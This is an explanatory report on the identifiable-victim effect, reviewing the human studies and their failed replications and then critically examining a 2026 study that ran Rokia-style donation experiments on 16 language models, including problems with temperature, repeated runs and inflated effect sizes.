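# The identifiable-victim effect in language models: do they value one named person above unnamed or statistical people?

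## The effect in people, and why its size is disputed

The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a specific, described victim than to unnamed or statistical victims in equal need. Psychologists usually test it with small sums of money. In the best-known test, from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), an experimenter paid people on a university campus five dollars to fill in a survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger or even starvation. Others read that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi and that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed immediate food aid. Everyone then decided privately how much of the five dollars to give. Those who read about Rokia gave more than twice as much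 as those who read the statistics.

A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of human writing to continue a text, can also name a sum in response to the same two letters. Whether it too favours Rokia matters in practice because people already use such models for advice on charitable giving. Judging the model's response requires a comparison with people. The result most readers will have in mind, that donations doubled, comes from a literature that larger and stricter studies have since put in serious doubt.

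### Identification, number and proportion

An identified victim is presented with personal details such as a name, age, photograph or life story. An unidentified victim is a single person or small group mentioned without those details, such as "a child" or "eight children". Statistical victims appear only as numbers or rates in a population, like the three million children in Malawi.

Rokia's letter and the famine letter differ in more than identification. One is about a single girl and the other is about millions, and people often give less as the number of victims grows, which psychologists call compassion fade. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) covering 41 studies and 13,259 people, links larger groups of victims to less help. The letters also differ in the share of the group at risk. Small and colleagues point out that ten deaths in a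 community of 200 alarm people more than ten deaths in a population of many millions. Rokia is the extreme case because she is a group of one, so the whole group is in danger. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* lists the effect of proportions, the effect of identifying a victim and the preference for one victim over many as separate findings.

A donor who gives more to Rokia than to famine relief may be reacting to any of these. Few of the famous experiments cleanly isolate the effect of identification. To do so, an experimenter has to keep the number of victims and the size of the need fixed and add only the personal details, so that "a sick child" becomes "Rachel, aged two".

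The effect of identification may also depend on the number of victims. The singularity effect is the finding that identification raises help for one victim but not for a group. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) instead uses the term for the simpler tendency to help one identified person more than several identified people.

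### From Schelling to the laboratory

The American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished individual lives from statistical lives in a 1968 essay on what it is worth to prevent a death. He wrote that the death of a particular person stirs anxiety, guilt and awe, and that most of this feeling disappears when the death is statistical. Schelling's claim was an observation, and it proved difficult to test.

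Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, pointed out that a text that identifies a victim also informs the donor about the victim, and the donor may be responding to the information. To separate the two, they identified victims without describing them. They adapted the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. Some participants kept their money, others (the "victims") lost theirs, and those who kept their money could give some to a victim they knew only by a number. That number was drawn either before or after the donor decided how much to give. People gave more when it had already been drawn, although they knew nothing about the person in either case.

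A field experiment for Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for families in need, had the same result. Donors who read that the family "has been selected" gave more than donors who read that it "will be selected", and neither group learned which family it was. If this result is sound, identifying a recipient increases giving even when it tells donors nothing about the recipient. By contrast, the two designs that researchers later used with language models both give the donor a description to respond to.

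### Rokia and the five dollars

The Rokia paper appeared online in 2006 and in print in 2007, the date most later authors use. Its first experiment had 121 participants. After the survey, each received five one-dollar bills, an envelope and one of the two letters. Rokia's letter included her picture. Among participants who received nothing else to read, the mean gift was $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 for the statistical victims. The identifiability gap is the mean gift to the identified victim minus the mean gift in the comparison condition, which here was $1.66.

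A gap in dollars is hard to interpret without knowing how much gifts vary from donor to donor. Cohen's d accounts for this by dividing the difference between two group means by the groups' pooled standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's gift and the group's mean. Across all participants in the first experiment, including those who had read a short lesson (described below), Rokia's donors gave $2.12 on average, with a standard deviation of $2.13, and the others gave $1.21, with a standard deviation of $1.67. The pooled standard deviation is about $1.91, so d is 0.91 divided by 1.91, or 0.48. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the pooled standard deviation had been only 50 cents, the same 91-cent difference would have given a d of about 1.8. With the actual standard deviation, a d of 0.10 would correspond to a difference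 of 19 cents.

Small and colleagues mainly wanted to study whether teaching people about the effect would change how they gave. Half the participants first read a paragraph explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics, with the example of "Baby Jessica", a child in Texas who fell into a well and drew over $700,000 in donations. This lesson removed the effect by lowering gifts to Rokia. Her mean gift fell from $2.83 to $1.36, while gifts to the statistical victims changed little, from $1.17 to $1.26. A second experiment tested whether participants had taken the lesson as a hint to give Rokia less. All 99 participants received the lesson, which described the same tendency either as giving more to identified victims or as giving less to statistical ones. The phrasing made no difference, and all four means lay between $1.00 and $1.43.

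Simply adding statistics to Rokia's story had a similar effect. In the third experiment, with 159 people, donations averaged $2.38 after a letter about Rokia, $1.14 after one with famine figures, and $1.43 after one with both.

In the fourth experiment, 165 people did one of two short tasks before seeing a letter, with no lesson or added figures. Some did arithmetic, such as working out how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds. Others wrote down what they felt on hearing words like "baby". Rokia received $2.34 after the feelings task and $1.19 after the arithmetic. The statistical victims received about the same after either task ($1.45 and $1.54).

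Small and colleagues concluded that sympathy drives gifts to an identified victim and that deliberate thought dampens it, whereas statistics arouse too little sympathy for thought to dampen. The pattern across the four experiments fits this account, but the direct evidence on feelings is weaker. In the first experiment, participants rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and these ratings did not differ significantly between those who read about Rokia and the others. Feelings correlated more strongly with gifts among participants who read about Rokia but not the lesson (.55, against .33 to .39 in the other groups), which the researchers considered at least suggestive of a special link between feeling and giving when the victim is identifiable. The statistics for the fourth experiment also contain an error. The same test value, F = 3.49, appears for two different comparisons,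 first with p = .063 and then with p < .01, but only the first pairing is arithmetically possible. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.)

### One sick child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, wanted to know whether identification works for groups as well. They had 247 students at the Hebrew University read about one sick child, or eight, whose lives depended on an expensive new drug. The cost was 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000, in both versions, and the treatment would reach all eight children or none, which kept the proportion at risk constant. Students then stated how much they would give. The money was hypothetical. The mean amounts, in shekels, were these:

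| Details about the victims | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.17 | 44.11 |
| Age | 26.45 | 46.97 |
| Age and name | 73.19 | 44.74 |
| Age, name and photograph | 83.90 | 43.48 |

The amounts in the column for eight children stay about the same, while those for one child fall when students learn only the age and then rise. The effect of identification thus depended on the number of victims, and this interaction was significant, though not by much (p < .042). Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 123 shekels around a mean of 73 for the named child without a photograph. As a result, only the photograph produced a reliable difference from the unidentified child. The condition with a name and an age but no picture, which is closest to a text prompt for a language model, did not differ significantly from any other.

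A second experiment, with 112 students, compared only the two extremes, giving either no details or an age, name and photograph. The mean contribution for the single child was 36.1 shekels without these details and 52.9 with them. For the group, it fell from 45.4 to 29.9 when the details were given, though this fall was not significant on its own. Nearly half of the interaction in the raw means therefore came from lower contributions to the identified group, so the finding differs a little from the simple account in which identifying victims increases giving. Students also rated their distress on a seven-point scale. It averaged 5.3 for the identified single child, 3.96 for the unidentified one, and 4.4 for the group whether or not it was identified. Ratings of sympathy and compassion showed no such pattern.

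In their third experiment, Kogut and Ritov used real money. They paid 78 students ten shekels each, and students gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to eight identified children. This large difference (a Cohen's d of about 0.7) is evidence that people prefer one identified child to several. But the experiment had no unidentified victims, so it doesn't show how much identification contributed. Kogut and Ritov add that all their victims were attractive young children from the students' own society, and that they would not expect the effect for victims who arouse less emotion.

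### The doubts

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found a correlation of r = .05 between identification and help. This is a Cohen's d of about 0.10, roughly a fifth of the Rokia result. The three studies with the most statistical power found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and r = .004. The effect was reliable mainly when appeals, like Rokia's letter, asked for money and showed a photograph of a single child in poverty who bore little blame for the situation.

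Pooled averages run too high when positive results are more likely to be published. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same collection with a method designed for this problem in *Robust Bayesian Meta-Analysis* (Maier, Bartoš and Wagenmakers, 2023). The method averages the estimates of many statistical models, with and without publication bias and with and without a true effect, and gives more weight to the models that the data support. The model-averaged effect was r = .002. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect was 14.93, meaning that the data were about 15 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one.

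Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a general critique of this averaging technique, describes how it can pull an estimate towards zero twice. The default settings treat small effects as more plausible before any data come in, which might shrink a true effect of .20 to .10. Averaging with models that fix the effect at exactly zero might then halve it again. A zero average can also conceal positive effects in some situations and negative ones in others. These are good reasons not to treat .002 as a precise measurement, but they give little support to the original result, because the largest single studies and the new experiments that follow don't average models and also point to an effect near zero.

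Maier, Wong and Feldman also reran the Rokia experiment. Theirs is the only replication listed for *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's online atlas of replications, which records it as failed. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation in gifts that identification accounts for once other factors are set aside, was .06 in the original and .000 in the replication, where the 95% confidence interval reached up to .003. That upper limit corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.11, so the interval excludes anything close to the original effect but just includes the small one that Lee and Feeley estimated.

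The second experiment of Kogut and Ritov also failed to replicate. In a preregistered replication published in 2024, 1,835 Americans read about the sick child or the eight sick children and stated how much of an imagined $5 they would give. Neither identifying the children nor changing their number made a difference, and the interaction between the two was .00, compared with .062 on the same measure in the original. The identified single child did not cause more distress either. The experiment could detect some effects, since people offered less to children described as Russian than to children described as American (d = 0.24). Its weakness is a ceiling effect, the loss of information when answers pile up at the top of the scale. The average offer was about $3, and around 36% of those who read about identified American children offered the full $5.

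Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, suspected that the effect came from the wording of the original appeals, because Rokia's letter differs from the famine letter in format and content as well as in identification. They wrote two nearly identical appeals, one about Rokia and the other about "girls across the East African country of Kenya", and showed them to 1,085 Americans with a photograph of a child, a map or no picture. They found no difference in donations between the two appeals (p = .96), and the photograph did not change that. Their earlier experiment, with 924 people, compared appeals about one named woman, five named women, millions of women, and one woman together with the millions. It found no difference in donations, feelings or support for aid policies. They calculated that each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of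 .11, so they could have missed an effect of .05.

The series by Moche and colleagues may be the most informative of the null results, because it distinguishes what people felt from what they gave. In five studies with 7,996 participants, they varied, among other things, how much donors learned about a child in need. One appeal asked for Christmas presents for 20 kindergarten children from poor families, and its fullest version introduced Laura, aged four, with a photograph and a description of her parents' poverty. Such details made people feel more but did not make them give more. In the first study, the mean hypothetical gift was $64.20 with a child's photograph and $72.64 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a study about childhood cancer, a personal letter from parents raised less than a description of the hospital's work. If sympathy produces the effect, as the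 original researchers believed, more sympathy should have led to larger gifts.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not restored support for the effect, though it suggests one place where the effect might still be found. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a working paper by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam that sorts claims about charitable giving by how well they replicate. The identifiable-victim effect failed to replicate in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before the results are known. About 60% of the replications in the review agreed with the original study, so failure is not the norm in this field.

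*Cognitive abstraction increases prosociality when loyalty is valued lowly* (July 2025) compared abstract and concrete descriptions of a charitable cause and measured how much each donor valued loyalty. Abstract descriptions increased help from donors who valued loyalty little and decreased it from those who valued it highly. A sample with both kinds of donor could therefore show almost no average effect even if many individuals respond strongly. This might explain the failed replications, but nobody has yet shown that it does, and the difference between abstract and concrete descriptions is broader than the difference between an unnamed child and a named one.

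### What defenders can reply

One reply is that people may distinguish less between victims when they are not giving up real money. Rokia's donors held actual banknotes. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, also collected real contributions. People gave more to a single identified child than to an identified group in separate evaluation, when each donor saw only one of the two, but the difference disappeared in joint evaluation, when donors saw both side by side. By contrast, participants in the failed replication of the sick-child experiment imagined having five dollars, and Hart and colleagues' participants pledged part of a $50 prize that they would probably never win.

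This point has some merit, but less than it seems. The sick-child experiments that first showed the interaction also used hypothetical money, and studies with real money have not reliably reproduced the effect. Lesner and Rasmussen's field experiment, which Hart and colleagues cite, compared postal appeals about an identifiable victim with appeals based on statistics and found no difference in response.

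Hart and colleagues tested undistorted photographs of three different children and found no effect. This weakens the argument that the replication failed because it used slightly distorted versions of the original pictures. That argument had seemed a better defence of the original result, because the sick-child experiment found a significant effect only with a picture.

The remaining possible explanation is that the newer appeals were not vivid enough to move anyone. This fits poorly with the defenders' own best evidence, because Small and Loewenstein obtained their effect with only a number and no vivid detail. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* cites that experiment for the view that even the subtlest differences between identified and statistical victims can have dramatic consequences for generosity. If that were generally true, a name, a face and a story should have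 been more than enough to produce the effect for Moche and colleagues.

The sensible human benchmark for language models is an average effect between zero and a d of about 0.10. The 0.48 from the first Rokia experiment is better treated as an early, high estimate under favourable conditions. A model that matched it would show a stronger preference than people seem to have on average.

### Terms from the experiments on models

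A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a charity letter with a blank for the donation, it continues the page as similar pages in its training data tend to continue. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and produce answers that human raters like. Nearly all public chat systems are instruction-tuned.

Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. At 0 the output is nearly fixed, so a hundred runs of one prompt may yield the same donation every time. Higher settings make the amounts vary more. This affects any comparison with people because Cohen's d divides the difference between two average donations by the spread of the donations. A model whose answers hardly vary can produce a very large d even when the averages differ by only a few cents.

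A persona is a role that the prompt gives the model, such as "participant in a study" or "adviser to a charity". A model has no money of its own and has not been paid five dollars to fill in a survey, so the experimenter has to describe that situation in the prompt. The model may respond differently to the same letter when given a different role.

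## How a donation experiment is run on a language model

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) ran the Rokia experiment and nine others on 16 language models and collected 51,955 usable answers. Each answer came from one trial, in which a program sent a model a prompt and extracted a dollar amount from the reply.

### One trial, from prompt to number

The prompt begins by telling the model that it has just earned $5.00 for completing a survey. It can donate any part of this to Save the Children, which will spend the money on the food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia. One of two victim texts follows, both adapted from the letters in the original experiment.

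The identified-victim text describes Rokia's poverty and hunger and says that any donation will go to her and improve her life. The charity will work with her family and community to help feed her and provide schooling, basic medical care and hygiene lessons. The statistical text names no recipient. It says that food shortages are affecting millions of people in Malawi and Ethiopia, that poor rains in Zambia have cut maize production by 42 percent and left three million people facing hunger, and that four million Angolans, a third of the population, have had to flee their homes.

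Each text has four alternative versions. The alternatives to the statistical text paraphrase it, and the alternatives to Rokia's text replace her with another child, such as Moussa, a nine-year-old boy from Niger. Researchers need several versions because small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes tests of moral dilemmas in which many of the models' apparent preferences reversed when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

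After reading the victim text, the model states how much of the $5.00 it would donate, choosing a whole-dollar amount from $0 to $5. It then rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how upsetting the situation is, how sympathetic and how touched it felt, how far helping is its moral responsibility, and how appropriate it is to give. The reply must put the donation on the first line, followed by the ratings and then a short explanation. Because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, the ratings and explanation come too late to influence the amount unless the model reasons before replying.

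A program then searches the reply for an explicit amount, such as "$4" after the word "DONATION". If it finds none, it tries looser patterns that also match phrases like "about four dollars", and finally looks for text that resembles the expected format. Raiyan checked this procedure against replies labelled by hand and found no errors among the replies the program could read. The analysis leaves out replies it couldn't read, which matters most for base models because they often don't follow the required layout. In the first experiment's results by model, each of the two base models appears at only one of the two temperatures, and one of them has just 18 readable answers there, compared with 30 for most other models.

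### Roles, models and experiments

Experiment 1 also varied the role that the model was to play. Some prompts assigned no persona. Others told the model that it was a participant in a behavioural economics study who should answer honestly, as a person would, or an adviser helping someone decide how much to give. The question itself had three framings: how much the model would donate, how much a typical person should donate, and what the model would advise someone else to donate. Experiments 2 to 10 used only the participant persona and the first of these questions. (The paper is not consistent on these details. Its description of Experiment 1 mentions two persona settings, but its table of experiments and its appendix have three. The main text also mentions three versions of each victim text, whereas the appendix, which prints the prompts, has five, and the published averages fit five.)

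The models came from nine developers. Some model names include a number that gives the model's size. For example, "70B" means 70 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Type | Models |
|---|---|
| Base models, weights public | LLaMA 3 8B Base, LLaMA 3 70B Base (Meta) |
| Trained further, weights public | LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, LLaMA 3 70B Instruct (Meta); GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI); DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek); Qwen3 235B (Alibaba); Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot); Granite 3.3 8B (IBM) |
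| Trained further, weights private | GPT 5.2 (OpenAI); Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic); Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google); Grok 4 (xAI) |

Raiyan describes GPT 5.2, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 as "reasoning-specialist and frontier alignment models". The group's boundary is unclear because other models on the list, including both GPT-OSS models, can also reason before they answer. Whether GPT 5.2 reasons depends on a setting, which is "none" by default according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page. The same page recommends a newer model, and the other developers have also released newer ones, so the results describe models from early 2026 or earlier.

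The ten experiments varied the following. "Victim type" means the choice between an identified victim and statistical victims.

| No. | What varied | Usable trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Victim type, persona, framing of the question | 3,726 |
| 2 | Victim type, with or without a lesson about the effect | 3,798 |
| 3 | Victim type, with three different statements about the effect | 5,685 |
| 4 | Rokia alone, statistics alone, or both together | 3,903 |
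| 5 | Victim type, after an arithmetic task or a feelings task | 3,701 |
| 6 | Victim type, with four kinds of reasoning instruction | 8,238 |
| 7 | Number of victims, from one to three million, with or without added context | 2,492 |
| 8 | One child or eight, with four levels of detail | 8,275 |
| 9 | Six levels of detail about one child | 6,148 |
| 10 | Victim type, in the United States, Moldova or West Africa | 5,989 |

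The lesson and tasks in Experiments 2 and 5 come from the Rokia paper, and Experiment 8 is based on the study that compared one sick child with eight. In the last three experiments, the donations are for medical treatment instead of famine relief. These experiments also replace the five ratings with twelve, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Five of the twelve are about distress, and five are about sympathy and related feelings.

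### Two temperatures

Raiyan ran each prompt ten times at temperature 0.7 but only three times at temperature 0, because pilot tests showed almost no variation there. But temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a test in which 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. Experimenters also may not be able to set the temperature. Replicate, a service that hosts models for developers, lists no temperature among its inputs for Claude Opus 4.6. If Raiyan reached the model through a service like this, both sets of runs may have used the same temperature.

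A low temperature can also exaggerate the effect of wording. Suppose a model given one version of a text answers $5 with a probability of 60% and $3 with a probability of 40%, and a paraphrase reverses these odds. With ordinary sampling, the model draws its answers according to these odds, so the average gifts are $4.20 and $3.80. At temperature 0, the model always gives the likelier answer, so the gifts are $5 and $3, and the difference grows from 40 cents to $2. *GYROval* cites a general warning that lowering the temperature may only move variation from repeated runs of one prompt to differences between prompts.

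### What repeated runs can show

A model has no money to lose, so it is unclear what its donations measure. Raiyan leaves open whether they reflect stable preferences, habits of generous language or cues in the prompt. It is also unclear what the ratings measure, because a model can write "5" next to "upsetting" whether or not anything in it corresponds to being upset.

Running one prompt 100 times on one model only measures more precisely how that model responds to that prompt, whereas giving Rokia's letter to 100 people measures how 100 separate people respond. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares the repeated runs to a person who reads 40 sentences, providing 40 observations but still counting as one participant. Treating such observations as independent is called pseudoreplication, and it makes results look far more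 certain than they are.

Whether a study needs more texts or more models depends on its question. To find out whether one model favours identified victims, a researcher needs many different texts, because the result might be due to the wording of one of them. Experiment 1 had five texts of each type. A claim about language models in general requires testing many models. Raiyan tested 16, which were not fully independent because four belong to the LLaMA 3 family. Running the same prompts many more times would not help answer either question.

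The published averages suggest that the repeated runs added even less than this. At temperature 0.7, most models have 100 answers in the breakdown of Experiment 1, 50 for each type of victim. An average of 50 whole-dollar answers can be any multiple of two cents. But for all 13 models with 100 answers, both averages are multiples of 20 cents, as they would be if each of five texts received the same answer all ten times.

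The figures for LLaMA 3 70B Instruct fit this explanation exactly. It gave an average of $5.00 to identified victims and $4.20 to statistical ones, with a Cohen's d of 1.143. If the five statistical texts received $3, $3, $5, $5 and $5, ten times each, and the identified victims always received $5, both averages and d would match these figures. The 100 trials would then contain only ten distinct results. Software that stored the first reply to each prompt and reused it could have caused this, though the averages alone are not enough to establish it.

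Counting ten results instead of 100 barely changes the size of the effect (d falls from 1.14 to 1.03), but it makes the evidence much weaker. If there were no real effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a million experiments with 100 independent answers, but in about 14% of experiments with ten. Researchers would not normally accept a 14% probability as evidence of a difference.

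Raiyan's methods section treats repeated runs as non-independent and describes an analysis that adjusts for how generous each model is overall, but the printed tests seem to come from a simpler analysis. Experiment 2 has 3,798 trials in four conditions, and its main test has 3,794 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating random variation. This is the number of trials minus the number of conditions, as in an ordinary analysis that treats every answer as independent. Experiments 3, 5 and 10 follow the same pattern. The analysis described in the methods section also has no separate term for differences between texts, which Lin recommends when those differences matter. The p-values based on thousands of trials deserve little weight, but a supplementary calculation that gives each model one effect size avoids the worst of the problem.

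### How a small spread inflates Cohen's d

An invented example shows how fast Cohen's d grows as answers become more uniform. A model answers each of two prompts 50 times. It gives the identified victim $5 every time and statistical victims $4 on average. Only the spread of the gifts to statistical victims varies across cases.

| Answers for statistical victims | Gap | Pooled standard deviation | Cohen's d |
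|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of $3, 25 of $5 | $1.00 | $0.71 | 1.4 |
| 5 of $3, 40 of $4, 5 of $5 | $1.00 | $0.32 | 3.1 |
| 1 of $3, 48 of $4, 1 of $5 | $1.00 | $0.14 | 7.0 |
| 50 of $4 | $1.00 | $0.00 | undefined |

With 1,000 runs of each prompt and still only two stray answers, d would be about 32. d has no upper limit, and with no stray answers it cannot be calculated, because the formula divides by zero. This seems to have happened with Kimi K2.5 at temperature 0.7. It gave $5 to identified victims and $3 to statistical ones, a large gap, but the space for d is blank.

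LLaMA 3 70B Instruct produced the largest d in the study, 6.37, in Experiment 6, after it was instructed to think step by step. The model gave identified victims $5 with almost no variation and gave statistical victims less. Raiyan calls the figure an artifact of this uniformity. For example, d would be about that large if the model gave statistical victims $3 four times out of five and $4 otherwise, because the gap would be $1.80 and the pooled standard deviation about 28 cents. With the standard deviation of $1.91 found among people in the first Rokia experiment, the same gap would give a d of 0.94, which is still large but not unheard of.

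Other experiments have had the same problem. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, gave four models the materials of 14 psychology studies and collected 1,000 answers for each set-up. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, they found 12 effects larger than 4, the largest of which was 21.6. They took the studies from a large human replication project in which no effect exceeded 2, including those in the original experiments. Raising the temperature usually made the effects smaller, and in three cases changing it turned a significant positive effect into a significant negative one.

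Older models also gave very uniform answers. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to some questions about morality and politics in at least 99% of runs, although people disagreed widely about them. The paper calls this the "correct answer" effect, and it made some of the planned analyses impossible.

If d is larger in a model than in people, the model may therefore have a stronger preference, less varied answers or both. The identifiability gap in dollars is easier to interpret, and any comparison with people should report it alongside d.

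### When the answer is always $5

Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 3 8B Instruct gave the full $5 in every trial of Experiment 1, whoever the victim was. Both have a d of 0.00, but so would a model that strongly favoured Rokia if it was willing to give every victim the maximum. This is an extreme ceiling effect, and Raiyan rightly does not count the two models as showing no preference. Always giving $3 would be stronger evidence of no preference, because the model could have given Rokia more, although whole-dollar answers can still hide a small preference.

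The ceiling also distorts results when only gifts to the identified victim reach it, as with LLaMA 3 70B Instruct. If the survey had paid $10, the model might have given Rokia $8 and the statistical victims the same amount as before, so the gap in dollars may be too small. But the ceiling also removes all variation from the gifts to Rokia, which lowers the pooled standard deviation and raises d.

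## How strong the effect is, and how stable

In Experiment 1, the 16 models together gave an average of $4.06 to identified victims and $3.79 to statistical victims, a gap of 27 cents, or 7% of the smaller amount. Raiyan reports a pooled Cohen's d of 0.223 (p = 0.000002). In the first Rokia experiment, people who read the original letters without first being taught about the effect gave $2.83 to the identified victim and $1.17 to statistical victims. The models gave more than people did to both kinds of victim, but the gap between the two was much smaller.

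### The comparison with people

Raiyan describes the models' effect, a d of 0.223, as about twice the human effect, which Lee and Feeley put at about 0.10. In dollars, the two differ by only about 8 cents, because the models' answers varied less. Their standard deviations were $1.28 and $1.16, against a pooled $1.91 for the people in the first Rokia experiment, many of whom gave nothing, as Small and colleagues note. With the human spread, a d of 0.10 is a gap of 19 cents. The models' gap is 27 cents, which would be a d of 0.14 with the same spread.

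The human figure is also open to question. Raiyan calls a d of 0.10 the baseline for single victims, but it is Lee and Feeley's average over all their studies, including those with groups of identified victims. Their studies with a single identified victim averaged r = .10 (d of about 0.20), slightly below the models' 0.223. Those that used a group as the comparison, as Experiment 1 does, averaged r = .01 (d of about 0.02). The models' effect is 1.1 or 11 times the human one, depending on which baseline is used. In the discussion of the results, Raiyan even describes 0.223 as closely tracking the human baseline.

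A larger d than in people would not be unusual for a language model. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replication projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the published main effects from dozens of psychology experiments. Models in such projects often produced larger effects than people did, and sometimes produced significant effects where the original study had found none.

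### The models one by one

The average conceals large differences between models. The gaps below are the differences between the two published averages.

| Model | Identified | Statistical | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | +$1.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | +$1.60 | 1.55 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | +$0.99 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | +$0.87 | 1.00 |
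| Qwen3 235B | $4.29 | $3.40 | +$0.89 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | +$0.71 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | +$0.86 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | +$0.40 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | $5.00 | $4.90 | +$0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Instruct | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $3.15 | $3.30 | −$0.15 | −0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
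| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Base | $1.40 | $3.00 | −$1.60 | −0.70 |
| GPT 5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

Nine models gave more to identified victims and five gave more to statistical ones. The other two gave $5 every time. Without them, the pooled d rises from 0.223 to 0.265.

The models rank differently depending on whether the effect is measured as a gap in cents or as d. Gemini 3.1 Pro and LLaMA 3 70B Base have almost the same gap, 87 and 86 cents, but Gemini's d is twice as large because its answers varied less. Claude Opus 4.6 has a d of −0.30 from a difference of five cents.

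Raiyan sorts half of the models into three types. Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and LLaMA 3 70B Instruct are "hyper-empathic". GPT 5.2, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 are "rationally inverted", which Raiyan says means they favour statistical victims because their training made them weigh costs and benefits. The two models that always gave $5 are "safety-clamped". These types are only useful if a model stays in its group when the experimenter changes something unimportant, and the appendix allows one test of this.

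### Two temperatures

The appendix separates answers at temperature 0 from those at 0.7. These are the gaps for the models with answers at both settings, excluding the two that always gave $5.

| Model | Gap at 0 | Gap at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | +$1.60 | +$0.80 |
| Qwen3 235B | +$1.20 | +$0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +$0.40 | +$1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +$0.40 | +$0.80 |
| Grok 4 | +$0.40 | +$0.40 |
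| Kimi K2.5 | +$0.17 | +$2.00 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | +$0.40 | $0.00 |
| GPT 5.2 | +$0.40 | −$1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −$0.40 | +$2.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $0.00 | −$0.20 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.00 | −$0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −$0.20 | $0.00 |

GPT 5.2's effect size (d) falls from +0.44 at temperature 0 to −1.57 at 0.7, while GPT-OSS-120B's rises from −0.39 to +2.64. No model, including the three called "rationally inverted", favoured statistical victims at both temperatures.

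Raiyan calls the order of the models broadly consistent across temperatures. For the 13 models with a full set of answers at both temperatures, the rank correlation between the two lists of d values is about .34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Without GPT 5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, it is about .80. So most models roughly keep their place, but these two, which are in last and second place in the main table, do not.

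Raiyan attributes both reversals to the models' training or inner workings. On this account, GPT 5.2 learned conflicting aims, and the temperature determines which one it follows. But GPT-OSS-120B's figures are hard to reconcile with each other. At temperature 0.7, it gave identified victims an average of exactly $5.00 across 50 answers, so every answer must have been $5. A model that chooses $5 so consistently should also choose it at temperature 0, yet the average there was $3.80. This could happen if the model, which can reason before it answers, reached an unusual amount through its likeliest chain of reasoning. The figures make more sense if the 50 answers contain far fewer than 50 independent draws.

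### Totals that do not match

For all models together, the appendix lists these averages for Experiment 1:

| Temperature | Trials | Identified | Statistical | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 876 | $3.62 | $3.32 | $0.30 | 0.243 |
| 0.7 | 2,850 | $3.52 | $3.40 | $0.12 | 0.096 |

The effect is smaller at 0.7 because the gap fell from 30 cents to 12. Raiyan attributes the decrease to extra variation from random sampling, but the standard deviation hardly changed, rising from $1.25 to $1.29.

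These figures also conflict with the main result. The two groups of trials add up to the stated total of 3,726, but their averages for identified victims, $3.62 and $3.52, can't combine to give the overall average of $4.06. Weighted by the number of trials, the group averages come to about $3.55 for identified victims and $3.38 for statistical ones, a gap of 17 cents instead of 27.

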